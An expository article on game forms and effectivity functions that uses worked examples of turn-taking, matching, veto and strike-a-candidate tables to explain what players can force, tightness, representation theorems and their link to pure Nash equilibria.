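# What a player controls when different strategy pairs lead to the same outcome

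## Strategies, outcomes and four small examples

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which several people, called players, each make a choice and the combined choices determine the result. Most of the theory is about what a player ought to choose, but one can also ask how much of the result each player controlled, given the rules. This is not hard to answer when every combination of choices has its own result, because anyone who knows the result can work out what each player chose. It is harder when several combinations lead to the same result. For example, a motion that needs the votes of both the chair and the treasurer fails if either or both vote against it, and someone who hears only that it failed cannot tell how either of them voted.

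The difficulty is familiar in law. *Degrees of Causation* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) discusses harms that lawyers call non-severable, meaning that nobody can trace a particular part of the harm to a particular person's act. For example, several firms might release effluent into a river at the same moment and together cause damage that no single firm could have caused alone and that cannot be divided into a separate portion for each.

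A game form describes the rules of a game without the players' preferences. It is a table or function that gives an outcome for every combination of strategies, where a strategy is one of the choices open to a player. With two players, Alice picks a row of the table and Bob picks a column. Their two choices make up a strategy pair, and the cell where the row and column meet holds the outcome. Gurvich and Naumova (2021), in *Computing lexicographically safe Nash equilibria in finite two-person games*, write this as a function g: X × Y → Ω, where X is the set of Alice's strategies, Y is the set of Bob's and Ω is the set of outcomes. Every outcome in Ω must appear in the table, and it may appear more than once.

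Suppose Alice has chosen row x and Bob has not yet chosen a column. The possible outcomes are then those in her row, g(x) = {g(x, y) : y in Y}. This set is the outcome range of x, which Gurvich and Naumova call the support of the strategy. The outcome range of a column is defined in the same way.

A pure strategy is a choice of one row or one column. A mixed strategy is a lottery over pure strategies, such as a coin toss between two rows. A Nash equilibrium is a strategy pair in which neither player would gain by switching alone. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has an equilibrium if the players may mix, but some games have none in pure strategies. From here on, "strategy" without an adjective means a pure strategy.

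### Why preferences stay out

Equilibrium is the only one of these notions that depends on what the players want. The others belong to the game form, a term that Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, used for "a game without utilities attached to outcomes". Gibbard wanted to show that no significant voting system free of chance can rule out strategic voting, so he needed a theorem about the rules that would hold whatever the voters preferred. The drafters of a constitution cannot know the aims of the people it has to serve, and Miller (2007), in *Power in Game Forms*, recommends studying constitutions and electoral systems as game forms too.

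Giacomo Bonanno's textbook *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) uses an example from the British television show *Golden Balls*. Sarah and Steven each secretly pick "split" or "steal". If both split, they get $50,000 each. If only one steals, that player gets $100,000 and the other gets nothing. If both steal, both get nothing. Sarah should steal if she is greedy, but may do better to split if she values fairness and wishes Steven well. Her best choice depends on her preferences, but the possible outcomes of each choice do not. If she steals, she gets either $100,000 or nothing, depending on Steven's choice.

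Some researchers doubt that the rules alone are enough to measure power. *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) defines a player's power through her menu, roughly the outcomes she could have reached with different preferences while everyone else's stayed as they are. In a yes-or-no vote, the menu has two entries if her vote is decisive and one if it isn't, so her power depends on what the other voters want. A related objection is that analysis from the rules alone is too pessimistic. *Optimistic and pessimistic approaches for cooperative games* (2024) gives an example in which three agents consume a good and heavy consumption by some raises the marginal cost for the rest. If agents 2 and 3 may consume any amount, agent 1 can secure only a value of 0, because they could consume enough to price agent 1 out, even though they have no reason to do so. If they choose amounts that maximize their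 own revenue, agent 1 gets 1 or 2, depending on which of those amounts they choose.

These objections matter when we ask what a particular Alice can expect from a particular Bob, but less when we ask what the rules let Alice control. Someone who designs the rules before knowing who will play has only the rules to go on, and can add preferences to the table later if they become known. It is harder to work out the rules by watching players with fixed aims, because the options that none of them wanted never show up. The two approaches are also closer than the dispute suggests. *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* notes that in yes-or-no voting, the classic indices of voting power, which are computed from the rules, equal the expected size of the menu under natural assumptions about how the other voters' preferences are distributed.

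### The four tables

Four two-by-two tables are enough to show how differently control can work. The letters a, b, c and d stand for outcomes, in no order of preference.

| TURN-TAKING | Bob: left | Bob: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice: top** | a | a |
| **Alice: bottom** | b | c |

Here Alice either takes a, which ends the game, or lets Bob pick between b and c. Bob's "left" is a plan to pick b if Alice lets him choose. Alice's outcome ranges are {a} for top and {b, c} for bottom; Bob's are {a, b} for left and {a, c} for right. *Generalizing Gale's theorem on backward induction and domination of strategies* (Gurvich, 2018) lists this table among the positional game forms, which come from game trees where players move in turn and see all earlier moves.

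Two strategy pairs lead to a, because once Alice chooses a, Bob's plan never comes into play. If b happens, Alice passed up a and Bob chose b over c. For each outcome, we can state one condition on Alice's strategy and another on Bob's, and the outcome occurs exactly when both hold. Game forms in which this is true of every outcome are called rectangular.

| INDEPENDENT | Bob: left | Bob: right |
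|---|---|---|
| **Alice: top** | a | b |
| **Alice: bottom** | c | d |

Each cell has a different outcome. Alice's ranges are {a, b} and {c, d}, and Bob's are {a, c} and {b, d}. *Golden Balls* has this pattern because its four strategy pairs divide the money in four different ways. So does a dinner for which Alice chooses the food and Bob the wine. Neither can determine the whole meal alone, but Alice clearly controls the food and Bob the wine.

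| MATCHING | Bob: left | Bob: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice: top** | a | b |
| **Alice: bottom** | b | a |

All four outcome ranges are {a, b}. This is the table for Matching Pennies, a textbook game where two players each show a coin and the result depends on whether the coins match. A hallway light with a switch at each end works the same way. Alice can turn the light on or off whatever position Bob's switch is in, and Bob can do the same whatever position hers is in. If they must set their switches at the same moment, without seeing each other, neither can guarantee light or darkness.

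Riker (1964), in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, presents a definition by the political scientist James March on which the player whose choice leaves the smaller range of outcomes has more influence. Riker takes this to mean that a person who cannot narrow the range by acting has no control over the future. On this view, neither Alice nor Bob has any influence over the light in MATCHING. Wang (2026), in *Beyond Ability*, uses the same game to show that this view misses the control they have together. Neither player alone can guarantee a match or a mismatch, a condition Wang calls full inability, but together they can produce either. Their joint control is complete, but no share of it can be assigned to either player.

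MATCHING is also the standard example of a game without an equilibrium in pure strategies. Suppose Alice wants a and Bob wants b. In every cell, one of them doesn't get the outcome they want, and that player can always get it by switching strategies. Mixed strategies give the game an equilibrium, but neither player controls the outcome. If Alice tosses a fair coin, a has probability one half whatever Bob does, so she can guarantee that probability but can't ensure that a occurs.

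| VETO | Bob: left | Bob: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice: top** | a | a |
| **Alice: bottom** | a | b |

Outcome a can be read as "the motion fails" and b as "the motion passes". Top and left are votes against, bottom and right are votes in favor, and the motion passes only if both players vote in favor. For each player, voting against has range {a} and voting in favor has range {a, b}. These ranges describe the players' powers quite clearly, since either player can block the motion and neither can pass it alone.

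Suppose Alice and Bob both vote against the motion. It would still have failed if either one alone had voted in favor. Under the obvious test, an act is a cause only if the result would not have occurred without it, so neither vote counts as a cause. Philosophers call such a result overdetermined. Braham and van Hees give the example of three walkers who lift a tree trunk off an injured jogger when two would have been enough, so no single walker's effort was necessary or sufficient for the rescue. They adopt a weaker requirement from legal theory, the NESS test, which counts an act as a cause if it is a necessary element of some set of actual events that was sufficient for the result. Each vote against the motion is sufficient by itself to defeat it, so both votes pass the test.

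Passing the but-for test therefore doesn't imply the power to guarantee an outcome, or vice versa. In every cell of MATCHING, Alice and Bob could each have changed the outcome by choosing differently, although neither could guarantee any outcome. In VETO each player can guarantee a, but if both do so, neither passes the but-for test.

The order in which votes are counted can also complicate judgements about who caused an outcome. McHugh (2020), in *Moral Responsibility*, imagines a committee of a Chair and a CEO, both of whom vote no. The secretary opens the CEO's envelope first, declares the motion lost and never opens the Chair's. It seems odd to say that a vote nobody read caused anything, and McHugh takes this as a sign that a one-shot table leaves out some causal information. Yet McHugh also observes that the counting order doesn't change either voter's power over the result. A game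 form is thus a safer guide to what players could do than to who caused the outcome.

### Three senses of control

The examples pull the word "control" in several directions, which would not have surprised Riker, who found at least four distinct meanings in five formal definitions of power and doubted that a more general definition would ever reconcile them. For game forms it helps to ask who commits first and who gets to see it. Alice may be able to guarantee a result before she knows what Bob will do. She may be able to answer, that is, to bring the result about once she knows his choice, whatever that choice is. Or she may be able to leave certain results open, so that Bob decides between them. For Alice the possibilities are these (where she can secure a set of outcomes, she can trivially secure any larger one, so the table lists only the smallest):

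| | Alice can guarantee | Alice can reach by answering | Alice can leave to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| TURN-TAKING | a; "b or c" | a; "b or c" | b or c |
| INDEPENDENT | "a or b"; "c or d" | "a or b"; "c or d"; "a or d"; "b or c" | a or b; c or d |
| MATCHING | only "a or b" | a; b | a or b |
| VETO | a | a | a or b |

Guaranteeing is the most demanding of the three, since one strategy has to work against everything Bob might do. Game theorists call a set of outcomes forceable if a player can guarantee that the outcome will be in it. An effectivity function lists the forceable sets for every player and coalition. Being able to guarantee something does not mean being able to guarantee its opposite. In TURN-TAKING, Alice can guarantee that the outcome is a, and she can also guarantee that it isn't. Wang calls this full control. In VETO, she can guarantee a but not b. Wang's example of a one-sided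 power is an emergency shutdown that any of several monitors can trigger. A monitor can guarantee the shutdown but can't guarantee preventing it, because another monitor may trigger it. With two monitors, this is VETO with a as the shutdown.

Answering requires only a suitable reply to each of the other player's choices, and the replies may differ. Gurvich and Naumova call a complete plan of replies a response strategy. In MATCHING, Alice can guarantee nothing without seeing Bob's choice, but she can get whichever outcome she likes once she sees it. In INDEPENDENT, she can get "a or d" by playing top against left and bottom against right, but no single row guarantees it. INDEPENDENT therefore contains a small MATCHING game, even though control looked cleanly divided. In TURN-TAKING and VETO, seeing Bob's choice adds nothing she can count on. In VETO, for example, she can get b if he votes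 in favor, but not if he votes against. A game form is called tight if answering never secures more than guaranteeing.

A player can exercise power by leaving options open. When Alice votes in favor in VETO, she guarantees nothing, but she lets Bob decide, which she could have prevented. Chen, Ju and Ågotnes (2026), in *Representation theorems for actual and alpha powers over general concurrent game frames*, illustrate this with two robots at a warehouse gate. The senior robot can open the gate, close it or delegate to the junior one. In one version delegation works, and in the other the gate closes whatever the junior robot does. In both versions, the senior robot can guarantee an open gate or a closed one, and the junior robot can guarantee neither. But when delegation works, the senior robot also has an action with the outcome range {open, closed}, which lets the junior robot decide. It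 has no such action in the other version. Goranko and Enqvist built a logic around this kind of ability in 2018. Its formulas can state that a group has a joint strategy that secures the group's own goal and still enables the remaining players to achieve other goals of their choice.

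## How to list what each player can force

To find what Alice can force, you write down the outcome range of each row and cross out any range that contains a smaller one. You then add every larger set that contains one of the remaining ranges.

In TURN-TAKING, Alice's ranges are {a} and {b, c}. Neither contains the other, so both stay. Adding their supersets gives {a}, {b, c}, {a, b}, {a, c} and {a, b, c}, so she can force five of the seven non-empty sets of outcomes, all except {b} and {c}. Bob starts with {a, b} and {a, c} and adds only the whole set, {a, b, c}, so he can force three. In INDEPENDENT, each player can force two pairs, all four triples and the whole set, which makes seven of the fifteen non-empty sets. In MATCHING, each player can force only the whole set.

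VETO is the only one of the four tables in which the procedure crosses out a set. It crosses out {a, b}, the range of Alice's vote in favor, and then restores it as a superset of {a}. The resulting list of guarantees is correct, but it no longer shows that one of her strategies leaves b open. Goranko, Jamroga and Turrini, in *Strategic Games and Truly Playable Effectivity Functions* (2013), call the smallest sets the nonmonotonic core, and in a finite game this core completely summarizes what a player can force.

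The same procedure works for a coalition if we treat its members as one player who chooses a strategy for each of them. The effectivity function E assigns to each coalition C a family of sets E(C). A set X belongs to E(C) if C has a joint strategy s such that, for every joint strategy t of the other players, the outcome g(s, t) lies in X. When C contains everyone, each cell of the table is a joint strategy with a single outcome, so all the players together can force any non-empty set.

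A coalition can often force more than its members can separately. *Effectivity functions, game forms, games, and rights* (Peleg, 1998) works through an example of Gibbard's in which Angelina may stay single, marry Edwin or marry the judge, and nobody marries without consent. Angelina can guarantee that she stays single. Edwin can only rule out a marriage to himself, so the smallest set he can force the outcome into is {single, judge}. The judge's is {single, Edwin}. Together the two men can force {single} by both refusing to marry her. Angelina and Edwin together can force {Edwin}, which neither can force alone.

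### Why voting theorists wanted the list

Hervé Moulin and Bezalel Peleg introduced effectivity functions in *Cores of effectivity functions and implementation theory* (1982) to describe the blocking power of coalitions in a committee. Forcing the outcome into a set is the same as vetoing everything outside it. *Decomposable Effectivity Functions* (Otten, Borm and colleagues, 1995) explains that such a description was useful because, as Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved, every non-dictatorial voting rule with three or more alternatives can be manipulated by strategic voting. Anyone studying these rules therefore had to accept some manipulation and needed a way to say which groups had the opportunity for it.

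Under majority rule, a winning coalition can force any non-empty set of alternatives, and a losing coalition can force only the full set. Otten and colleagues also describe a more graded kind of power, in which a veto function gives each coalition a number of vetoes. A coalition with two vetoes can force every set that leaves out at most two alternatives.

### Answering instead of guaranteeing

The lists so far record what Alice can guarantee, which game theorists call the alpha version of the effectivity function. It requires a single row that works for every column. The beta version records what she can reach if she chooses her row after seeing the column, so it requires only that each column have some row that works.

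We can compute the beta version from Bob's outcome ranges. Alice can answer a column with a result in X exactly when that column's range contains a member of X. She therefore has beta power over X if and only if X shares at least one outcome with each of Bob's ranges. Equivalently, Bob cannot force the outcome to lie outside X. Checking the ranges is much faster than going through all of Alice's response strategies. A table with ten rows and ten columns has ten billion such strategies, because she can choose any of ten replies to each of ten columns.

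In INDEPENDENT, for example, Bob's ranges are {a, c} and {b, d}. Taking one outcome from each gives Alice's smallest beta sets, which are {a, b}, {a, d}, {b, c} and {c, d}. In TURN-TAKING, Bob's ranges are {a, b} and {a, c}. Alice's smallest beta sets are {a}, which meets both ranges, and {b, c}, which also meets both, though neither {b} nor {c} does alone. The full results, again listing only the smallest sets, are as follows.

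| | Alice, alpha | Alice, beta | Bob, alpha | Bob, beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TURN-TAKING | {a}; {b, c} | {a}; {b, c} | {a, b}; {a, c} | {a, b}; {a, c} |
| INDEPENDENT | {a, b}; {c, d} | {a, b}; {c, d}; {a, d}; {b, c} | {a, c}; {b, d} | {a, c}; {b, d}; {a, d}; {b, c} |
| MATCHING | {a, b} | {a}; {b} | {a, b} | {a}; {b} |
| VETO | {a} | {a} | {a} | {a} |

A player can force under beta everything they can force under alpha, since a row that works against every column can serve as the reply to each of them. Abdou (1995) calls a game form tight when the two versions are equal. *On Nash-Solvability of Finite Two-Person Tight Vector Game Forms* (2022) points out that in a tight game form, players with directly opposed interests need only fixed replies, which don't depend on the opponent's choice.

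A player's beta power becomes an alpha power if the player moves after seeing the other's choice. In Peleg's example, two people each wear a white or a blue shirt. If they dress at the same time, the table is INDEPENDENT, and neither can guarantee that the shirts match. If the second person dresses after seeing the first, the second can guarantee a match. Peleg concludes that dressing in turn does not faithfully represent a right to choose one's own shirt, because it gives the second person a power that the right doesn't include.

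### Two laws

The alpha version is monotonic and superadditive in every game form. Monotonicity means that if a coalition can force X, it can also force every set that contains X, because the same strategy does both. Superadditivity means that if two coalitions have no member in common, and one can force X while the other can force Y, then together they can force the intersection of X and Y. Each coalition plays its own strategy, so the outcome has to lie in both sets.

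Superadditivity implies that a coalition never loses power by gaining members, because the newcomers can always force the set of all outcomes, which doesn't weaken what the others can force. It also implies that if Alice can force X, Bob cannot force the outcome to lie outside X, since the two sets don't overlap and some outcome must occur. But superadditivity sets only a minimum on what a coalition can force. In Gibbard's marriage example, it implies that Edwin and the judge can together keep Angelina single, but not that Angelina and Edwin can marry.

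The beta version obeys monotonicity but can violate superadditivity. In MATCHING, Alice can respond to any choice of Bob's so that the outcome is a, and Bob can respond to any choice of hers so that the outcome is b, but no outcome is both a and b. Each power depends on moving second, and the players can't both move second. Alpha powers can be combined because no player needs to see another's choice first.

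Peleg mentions a case that seems to violate the law for alpha powers too. A taxi driver has the right to smoke when alone in the car, but a passenger may object and prevent it, so the driver and passenger together seem to have fewer rights than the driver has alone. Peleg treats such conflicts as marginal and assumes they do not occur. For forceable sets, the conflict disappears if the rules count the passenger as a player. Smoking is then not on the driver's list, even before the two act together, because the passenger can prevent it.

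Chen and colleagues imagine a second case, in which two agents are in a room with one chair. Either agent can sit down, but they can't both sit at once. If "sitting" is an action available to each agent, they have powers that they can't use together. A game form rules this out by requiring an outcome for every combination of strategies, including the one in which both agents try to sit. At most one of them gets the chair in that outcome, so at most one can guarantee getting it.

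### Two voters and three candidates

A small election shows how much of a table the effectivity function leaves out. Alice and Bob each strike one of three candidates, a, b and c. If they strike different candidates, the remaining one wins. If they strike the same candidate, two remain, and the rules must determine which one wins.

| | Bob strikes a | Bob strikes b | Bob strikes c |
|---|---|---|---|
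| **Alice strikes a** | b or c | c | b |
| **Alice strikes b** | c | a or c | a |
| **Alice strikes c** | b | a | a or b |

Gurvich counts the ways to complete this table. Each of the three diagonal cells allows two winners, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 game forms. In the row where Alice strikes a, the two cells off the diagonal contain b and c, and the diagonal cell repeats one of them, so the outcome range is {b, c} however we fill it. The other rows and the columns work the same way. In all eight tables, each player can force any pair of candidates but no single candidate, and the two players together can elect anyone. We get the same effectivity function from a veto function that gives each player one veto and the two players together two vetoes.

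So the eight tables have the same effectivity function, and even the same outcome ranges, but they are different games, and the differences can change who wins. Suppose Alice prefers c to b and b to a, while Bob prefers b to c and c to a. Suppose also that ties go to the candidate who comes first in the alphabet, so b wins if both strike a, and a wins if both strike b or both strike c. Striking a is then at least as good for Bob as any other choice, whatever Alice does. If Alice realizes this, she strikes b, and c wins.

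If we change a single cell so that c wins when both players strike a, striking a becomes Alice's best choice whatever Bob does. If Bob realizes this, he strikes c, and b wins. The change then makes c lose, even though it favors c in the only cell it affects. We couldn't have predicted this from the lists of forceable sets, because they are identical before and after the change.

Gurvich finds the same kind of difference without fixing the preferences. Some games can be solved by repeatedly discarding strategies that never do better than another. Of the eight tables, only the two with three different candidates on the diagonal can be solved this way for every possible set of preferences.

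### From a list back to a table

We can use the representation theorem to check whether any set of rules, or game form, could produce a given list of powers, such as one from a draft constitution. Assume that there are finitely many outcomes and that, according to the list, every coalition can force the set of all outcomes, no coalition can force the empty set, a coalition with no members can force only the set of all outcomes, and all the players together can force any non-empty set. Then some game form has exactly these powers if and only if the list is monotonic and superadditive. Moulin proved this in 1983, and Peleg's 1998 proof also covers infinite sets of outcomes.

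One direction is easy, since we have seen that every game form obeys the two laws. For the other direction, somebody has to build a game form from the list. In Peleg's construction each player's strategy has three parts:

1. The player makes a proposal, which names a coalition that includes the player and a set that this coalition can force. A proposal takes effect only if every member of the coalition makes it.
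2. The player picks a number. The sum of all the numbers determines which player has the final choice.
3. The player submits a selection plan, which names one outcome from every non-empty set of outcomes.

The outcome has to lie in every set whose proposal took effect. Superadditivity guarantees that these sets share at least one outcome. If they share several, the selection plan of the player with the final choice determines which one occurs.

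We can apply this to the powers from the veto vote. If Alice proposes {b, c} for herself alone and Bob proposes {a, c} for himself alone, both proposals take effect and c wins, just as if Alice had struck a and Bob had struck b. If both propose {b, c}, the numbers they pick determine whose selection plan applies. With two players, each picks 1 or 2, and we can use Alice's plan if the sum is even and Bob's if it is odd.

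Alice can force any pair, because a proposal for herself alone always takes effect. She can't force b, because Bob can prevent it whatever strategy she fixes. He can propose the set of all candidates for himself alone, which restricts nothing. At least two candidates then remain, since Alice can't narrow the field to one without him. He can also pick the number that gives him the final choice, and a selection plan that names someone other than b. Alice has therefore gained no power that wasn't on the list.

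The construction is general, but it uses many more strategies than needed. Alice chooses one of eleven proposals, four for herself alone and seven for the two of them. She also chooses one of two numbers and one of 24 selection plans. There are 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 plans because each of the three pairs offers two choices and the full set offers three. She therefore has 11 × 2 × 24 = 528 strategies, compared with three in the original vote. With five outcomes, the selection plans alone would number more than 300 billion.

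Boros, Elbassioni and colleagues (2010) note in *On effectivity functions of game forms* that the strategy sets in both Moulin's and Peleg's constructions can be doubly exponential in the size of the effectivity function. Their own construction needs strategy sets that are only linear in that size, so it could be used to produce a manageable table as well as to prove that suitable rules exist.

An earlier version of the paper, Boros, Elbassioni and colleagues (2009), reports that a computer can also check whether a list comes from a game form in polynomial time, which makes the check practical. It is harder to decide whether some game form gives every coalition at least the powers on the list. That problem is co-NP-complete, so a fast general method for it would also give fast methods for a large class of problems that computer scientists believe have none.

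The theorem guarantees that a suitable table exists, but the veto vote shows that it need not be the only one. Peleg sees this as an advantage, because a constitution can fix the distribution of power while each community in a divided country chooses its own procedure for exercising it. Logicians use the theorem to replace tables with lists of powers. Chen and colleagues explain that this loses no information a formal language could express, provided the language refers only to what coalitions can force.

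### What goes wrong with infinitely many outcomes

The logician Marc Pauly developed such a language, Coalition Logic, whose formulas state that a coalition can make something true. He wanted a representation theorem that also covered game forms in which some listed outcomes never occur. In such a game form, the coalition with no members can "force" some results, because they hold whatever anyone does. If outcome d appears nowhere in the table, for instance, the outcome is sure not to be d.

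Pauly called an effectivity function playable if it meets five conditions. It must be monotonic and superadditive, no coalition can force the empty set, and every coalition can force the set of all outcomes. The fifth condition, N-maximality, is that all players together can force a set of outcomes X unless the outcome is certain to lie outside X. Pauly stated as a theorem that the playable functions are exactly those that come from game forms.

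Goranko and colleagues found a counterexample with one player, whose outcomes are the natural numbers. The player can force every infinite set of numbers and no finite one, while the empty coalition can force every set that leaves out only finitely many numbers. All five conditions hold. Superadditivity, for example, holds because an infinite set stays infinite when we remove finitely many members. But no game form has these powers, because each strategy of a single player leads to one particular number, say 17, so the player can force the finite set {17}.

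Pauly's proof fails for the empty coalition. To show that a coalition can force X, the proof has the coalition's members name X as their choice. This works for any coalition with at least one member, but the empty coalition has no members to name X. The argument for the coalition of all players relied on the argument for the empty one, so it failed too.

Goranko and colleagues repaired the theorem by adding a condition. A playable function is truly playable if the sets that the empty coalition can force include a smallest one. Every game form meets this condition, because the smallest such set is the set of outcomes that appear in the table. The counterexample has no smallest set, because we can always remove one more number from a set that leaves out finitely many. Equivalently, a playable function is truly playable if, whenever all the players together can force a set, they can also force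 some single outcome in it. By the corrected theorem, an effectivity function comes from a game form exactly when it is truly playable.

*Modal Extensions of Łukasiewicz Logic for Modeling Coalitional Power* (Kroupa and Teheux, 2014) derives the corrected theorem from Peleg's by discarding the outcomes that never occur, applying Peleg's theorem to the rest, and then putting the discarded outcomes back. Peleg's theorem never had the gap because it assumes that all the players together can force any non-empty set of outcomes, including any single outcome.

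The correction changes nothing for finite sets of outcomes, because every playable function on a finite set is truly playable. Wang still uses Pauly's version, which is correct in the finite case. The correction also leaves the valid formulas of Coalition Logic unchanged, even for infinite sets, because the language cannot express the difference between playable and truly playable functions.

Adding a player can also repair the counterexample. The original player names an infinite set, and a second player, whom Goranko and colleagues call the decider, names a number. If the number belongs to the set, it is the outcome. Otherwise, the outcome is a default member of the set. The original player can now force exactly the infinite sets, as required. The indeterminacy that no one-player game form could accommodate now comes from the decider's choice, and the two players together can force any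 single number.

When there are infinitely many outcomes, the safe way to list forceable sets is to keep every outcome range and add all its supersets. Crossing out every range that contains a smaller one first could leave nothing. For example, Goranko and colleagues describe a truly playable function in which each of two players can force exactly the sets that leave out finitely many numbers. Some game form gives the players these powers, but neither player has a smallest forceable set, because each can always exclude one more number.

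## How to test whether the players' powers leave a gap

Suppose in INDEPENDENT Alice chooses meat or fish for dinner and Bob chooses red or white wine. Outcome a is meat with red wine, b is meat with white, c is fish with red and d is fish with white. If red wine suits meat and white wine suits fish, the wine suits the food in a and d. Alice can't guarantee a match, because Bob may pick the wrong wine. Bob can't guarantee a clash either, because Alice may pick the dish that goes with his wine. Alice fully controls the food and Bob fully controls the wine, but neither controls whether the wine suits the food.

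The set {a, d} is a gap in the players' powers. In general, a set X is a gap if Alice cannot force X and Bob cannot force its complement, the set of outcomes outside X. A game form is tight if it has no gaps. In a tight game form, if Alice wants the outcome to lie in X and Bob wants it to lie outside, one of them can force the result they want. By superadditivity, they can never both do so.

### Equivalent ways to state the test

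A gap is a set that Alice can reach by answering but cannot guarantee, so a game form is tight exactly when her alpha and beta lists are the same. It is enough to check one player, because either player can reach a set by answering exactly when the other cannot guarantee its complement. If Bob could reach some set Y by answering but couldn't guarantee it, the same would be true of Alice and the complement of Y, so her lists would already differ.

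Gurvich and Naumova define tightness through response strategies. A response strategy for Alice picks a row in reply to each column, which gives one outcome per column. Bob's response strategies pick a column in reply to each row, which gives one outcome per row. The game form is tight if any response strategy for Alice and any for Bob have at least one outcome in common. MATCHING is not tight, because Alice can get a in reply to every column and Bob can get b in reply to every row.

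A third version uses hypergraphs. A hypergraph is a family of subsets, called edges, of a ground set. Here the ground set is the set of outcomes, and each player has a hypergraph whose edges are the outcome ranges of that player's strategies. A transversal is a set that shares at least one member with every edge. It is minimal if removing any member would stop it from being a transversal. Two hypergraphs are dual if the edges of one that contain no other edge are exactly the minimal transversals of the other.

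Alice's smallest beta sets are the minimal transversals of Bob's ranges, and her smallest alpha sets are her own smallest ranges. A game form is therefore tight exactly when the two players' hypergraphs are dual. This version is useful because mathematicians have also studied duality in other fields. In logic, for example, duality relates two standard ways of writing a formula that contains "and" and "or" but no "not".

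### The four tables

We can also check a table for gaps by counting. With p outcomes there are 2^p sets of outcomes, including the empty set. If the game form is tight, then for each set X either Alice can force X or Bob can force its complement, but not both, so the number of sets Alice can force and the number Bob can force add up to 2^p. If the total is smaller, the difference is the number of gaps.

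| | Alice can force | Bob can force | Sets in all | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TURN-TAKING | 5 | 3 | 8 | none |
| INDEPENDENT | 7 | 7 | 16 | {a, d}; {b, c} |
| MATCHING | 1 | 1 | 4 | {a}; {b} |
| VETO | 2 | 2 | 4 | none |

The duality test gives the same results. In TURN-TAKING and VETO, the minimal transversals of Bob's ranges are exactly Alice's smallest ranges. In INDEPENDENT and MATCHING, some minimal transversals contain none of Alice's ranges, and those transversals are the gaps in the last column.

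A gap isn't necessarily a fault in the rules. We could close the gap in the dinner example by letting Bob choose the wine after hearing what Alice will cook, but this would give him more power than a right to choose the wine does, as in Peleg's shirt example.

### Gaps and equilibria

Tightness is defined without reference to preferences, yet it determines whether a game has an equilibrium in pure strategies. For a finite game form with two players, the following four conditions are equivalent:

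1. The game form is tight.
2. Every win-lose game on it has an equilibrium. In a win-lose game, each outcome is a win for one player and a loss for the other.
3. Every zero-sum game on it has an equilibrium. In a zero-sum game, the players rank the outcomes in opposite orders.
4. The game form is Nash-solvable, which means that it has an equilibrium whatever the players' preferences.

According to *On Nash-Solvability of Finite Two-Person Tight Vector Game Forms*, Jack Edmonds and D. R. Fulkerson showed in 1970 that tightness is equivalent to the win-lose and zero-sum conditions, and Gurvich added Nash-solvability to the equivalence in 1975. The equivalence fails for three players.

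The theorem reduces the number of games to check. With five outcomes, there are 2^5 = 32 ways to divide them into wins for Alice and wins for Bob. Each player can rank the five outcomes without ties in 120 ways, which gives 120 × 120 = 14,400 pairs of rankings. If all 32 win-lose games have an equilibrium, so do all 14,400 games with these rankings.

Some of the implications are easy to prove. A Nash-solvable game form has an equilibrium in every zero-sum game, and win-lose games are a special case of zero-sum games. If a game form has a gap X, then some win-lose game on it has no equilibrium. To construct one, let Alice win if the outcome is in X and Bob win otherwise. In any cell where Alice loses, she can switch to a row where she wins, because every column contains an outcome in X. In any cell where Bob loses, he can switch to a column where he wins, because every row contains an outcome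 outside X. Somebody loses in every cell, so no cell is an equilibrium. In the dinner example, there is no equilibrium if Alice wants the wine to suit the food and Bob wants it to clash.

Every zero-sum game on a tight game form also has an equilibrium. Let w be the best outcome, by Alice's ranking, for which she can force "w or better". She cannot force "better than w", so by tightness Bob can force "w or worse". If both use these strategies, the outcome is w. Neither player can gain by switching alone, because the other's strategy rules out every outcome they prefer to w. Edmonds and Fulkerson called their result the Bottle-Neck Extrema Theorem (Gurvich and Koshevoy 2017, *Monotone bargaining is Nash-solvable*).

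This argument depends on the players having opposed interests. When Bob stops Alice from getting more than w, he also does the best he can for himself, because whatever is bad for her is good for him. If their interests partly agree, the column that limits Alice might also give Bob a poor result, and he would want to switch. A proof for arbitrary preferences has to find a column that limits Alice to an outcome Bob is content with.

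### A proof by safest strategies

Gurvich and Naumova find such a column by starting from a row that is a lexicographically safe strategy for Alice. A safe strategy in the usual sense makes the worst possible outcome as good as it can be. A lexicographically safe strategy also uses the rest of the outcome range to break ties. To compare two ranges, Alice finds the worst outcome that belongs to only one of them. The range without that outcome is safer, so a range is always safer than any larger range that contains it. Her lexicographically safe strategies are the rows with the safest range, and she can find them without knowing anything about Bob's preferences.

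We can assume that neither player is indifferent between any two outcomes, because tiny changes to the payoffs will break any ties and can remove equilibria but not create them. The proof then has five steps. I give them in terms of forceable sets, whereas Gurvich and Naumova use transversals.

1. Alice chooses a lexicographically safe row. Call its outcome range A.
2. Let w be Bob's favorite outcome in A.
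3. Let S contain all the other outcomes in A and every outcome that Alice prefers to w. Alice cannot force S. A row that did so would avoid w, and any outcomes in its range that were not in A would be better for her than w. Its range would be safer than A, but A is already the safest.
4. By tightness, Bob has a column whose range lies outside S. Since w is the only member of A outside S, this column meets Alice's row in w. Everything else in the column's range is worse for Alice than w.
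5. The row and the column form an equilibrium. Bob can't improve, because w is his favorite outcome in A. Alice can't improve, because w is her favorite outcome in the column's range.

In Gurvich and Koshevoy's bargaining game, for example, Alice owns two paintings and Bob owns two sculptures. In each pair, number 1 is the newer piece and number 2 the older. Alice states which sculpture she would accept for each painting, and Bob states which painting he would accept for each sculpture. A player who asks for the other's older piece in return for their newer one must also ask for it in return for their older one, so each player has three strategies. A deal is an exchange that both have said they would accept, and 12 means the exchange of painting 1 for sculpture 2.

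| | Bob: painting 1 for either | Bob: same number | Bob: painting 2 for either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice: sculpture 1 for either** | 11 | 11 | 21 |
| **Alice: same number** | 11 | 11 or 22 | 22 |
| **Alice: sculpture 2 for either** | 12 | 22 | 22 |

The rules must specify one of the two possible deals in the middle cell, but the ranges are the same either way. Alice's are {11, 21}, {11, 22} and {12, 22}. Bob's are {11, 12}, {11, 22} and {21, 22}. A transversal of Bob's ranges that contains 11 also needs 21 or 22, and one that doesn't contain 11 needs both 12 and 22. The minimal transversals are therefore Alice's three ranges, so the game form is tight.

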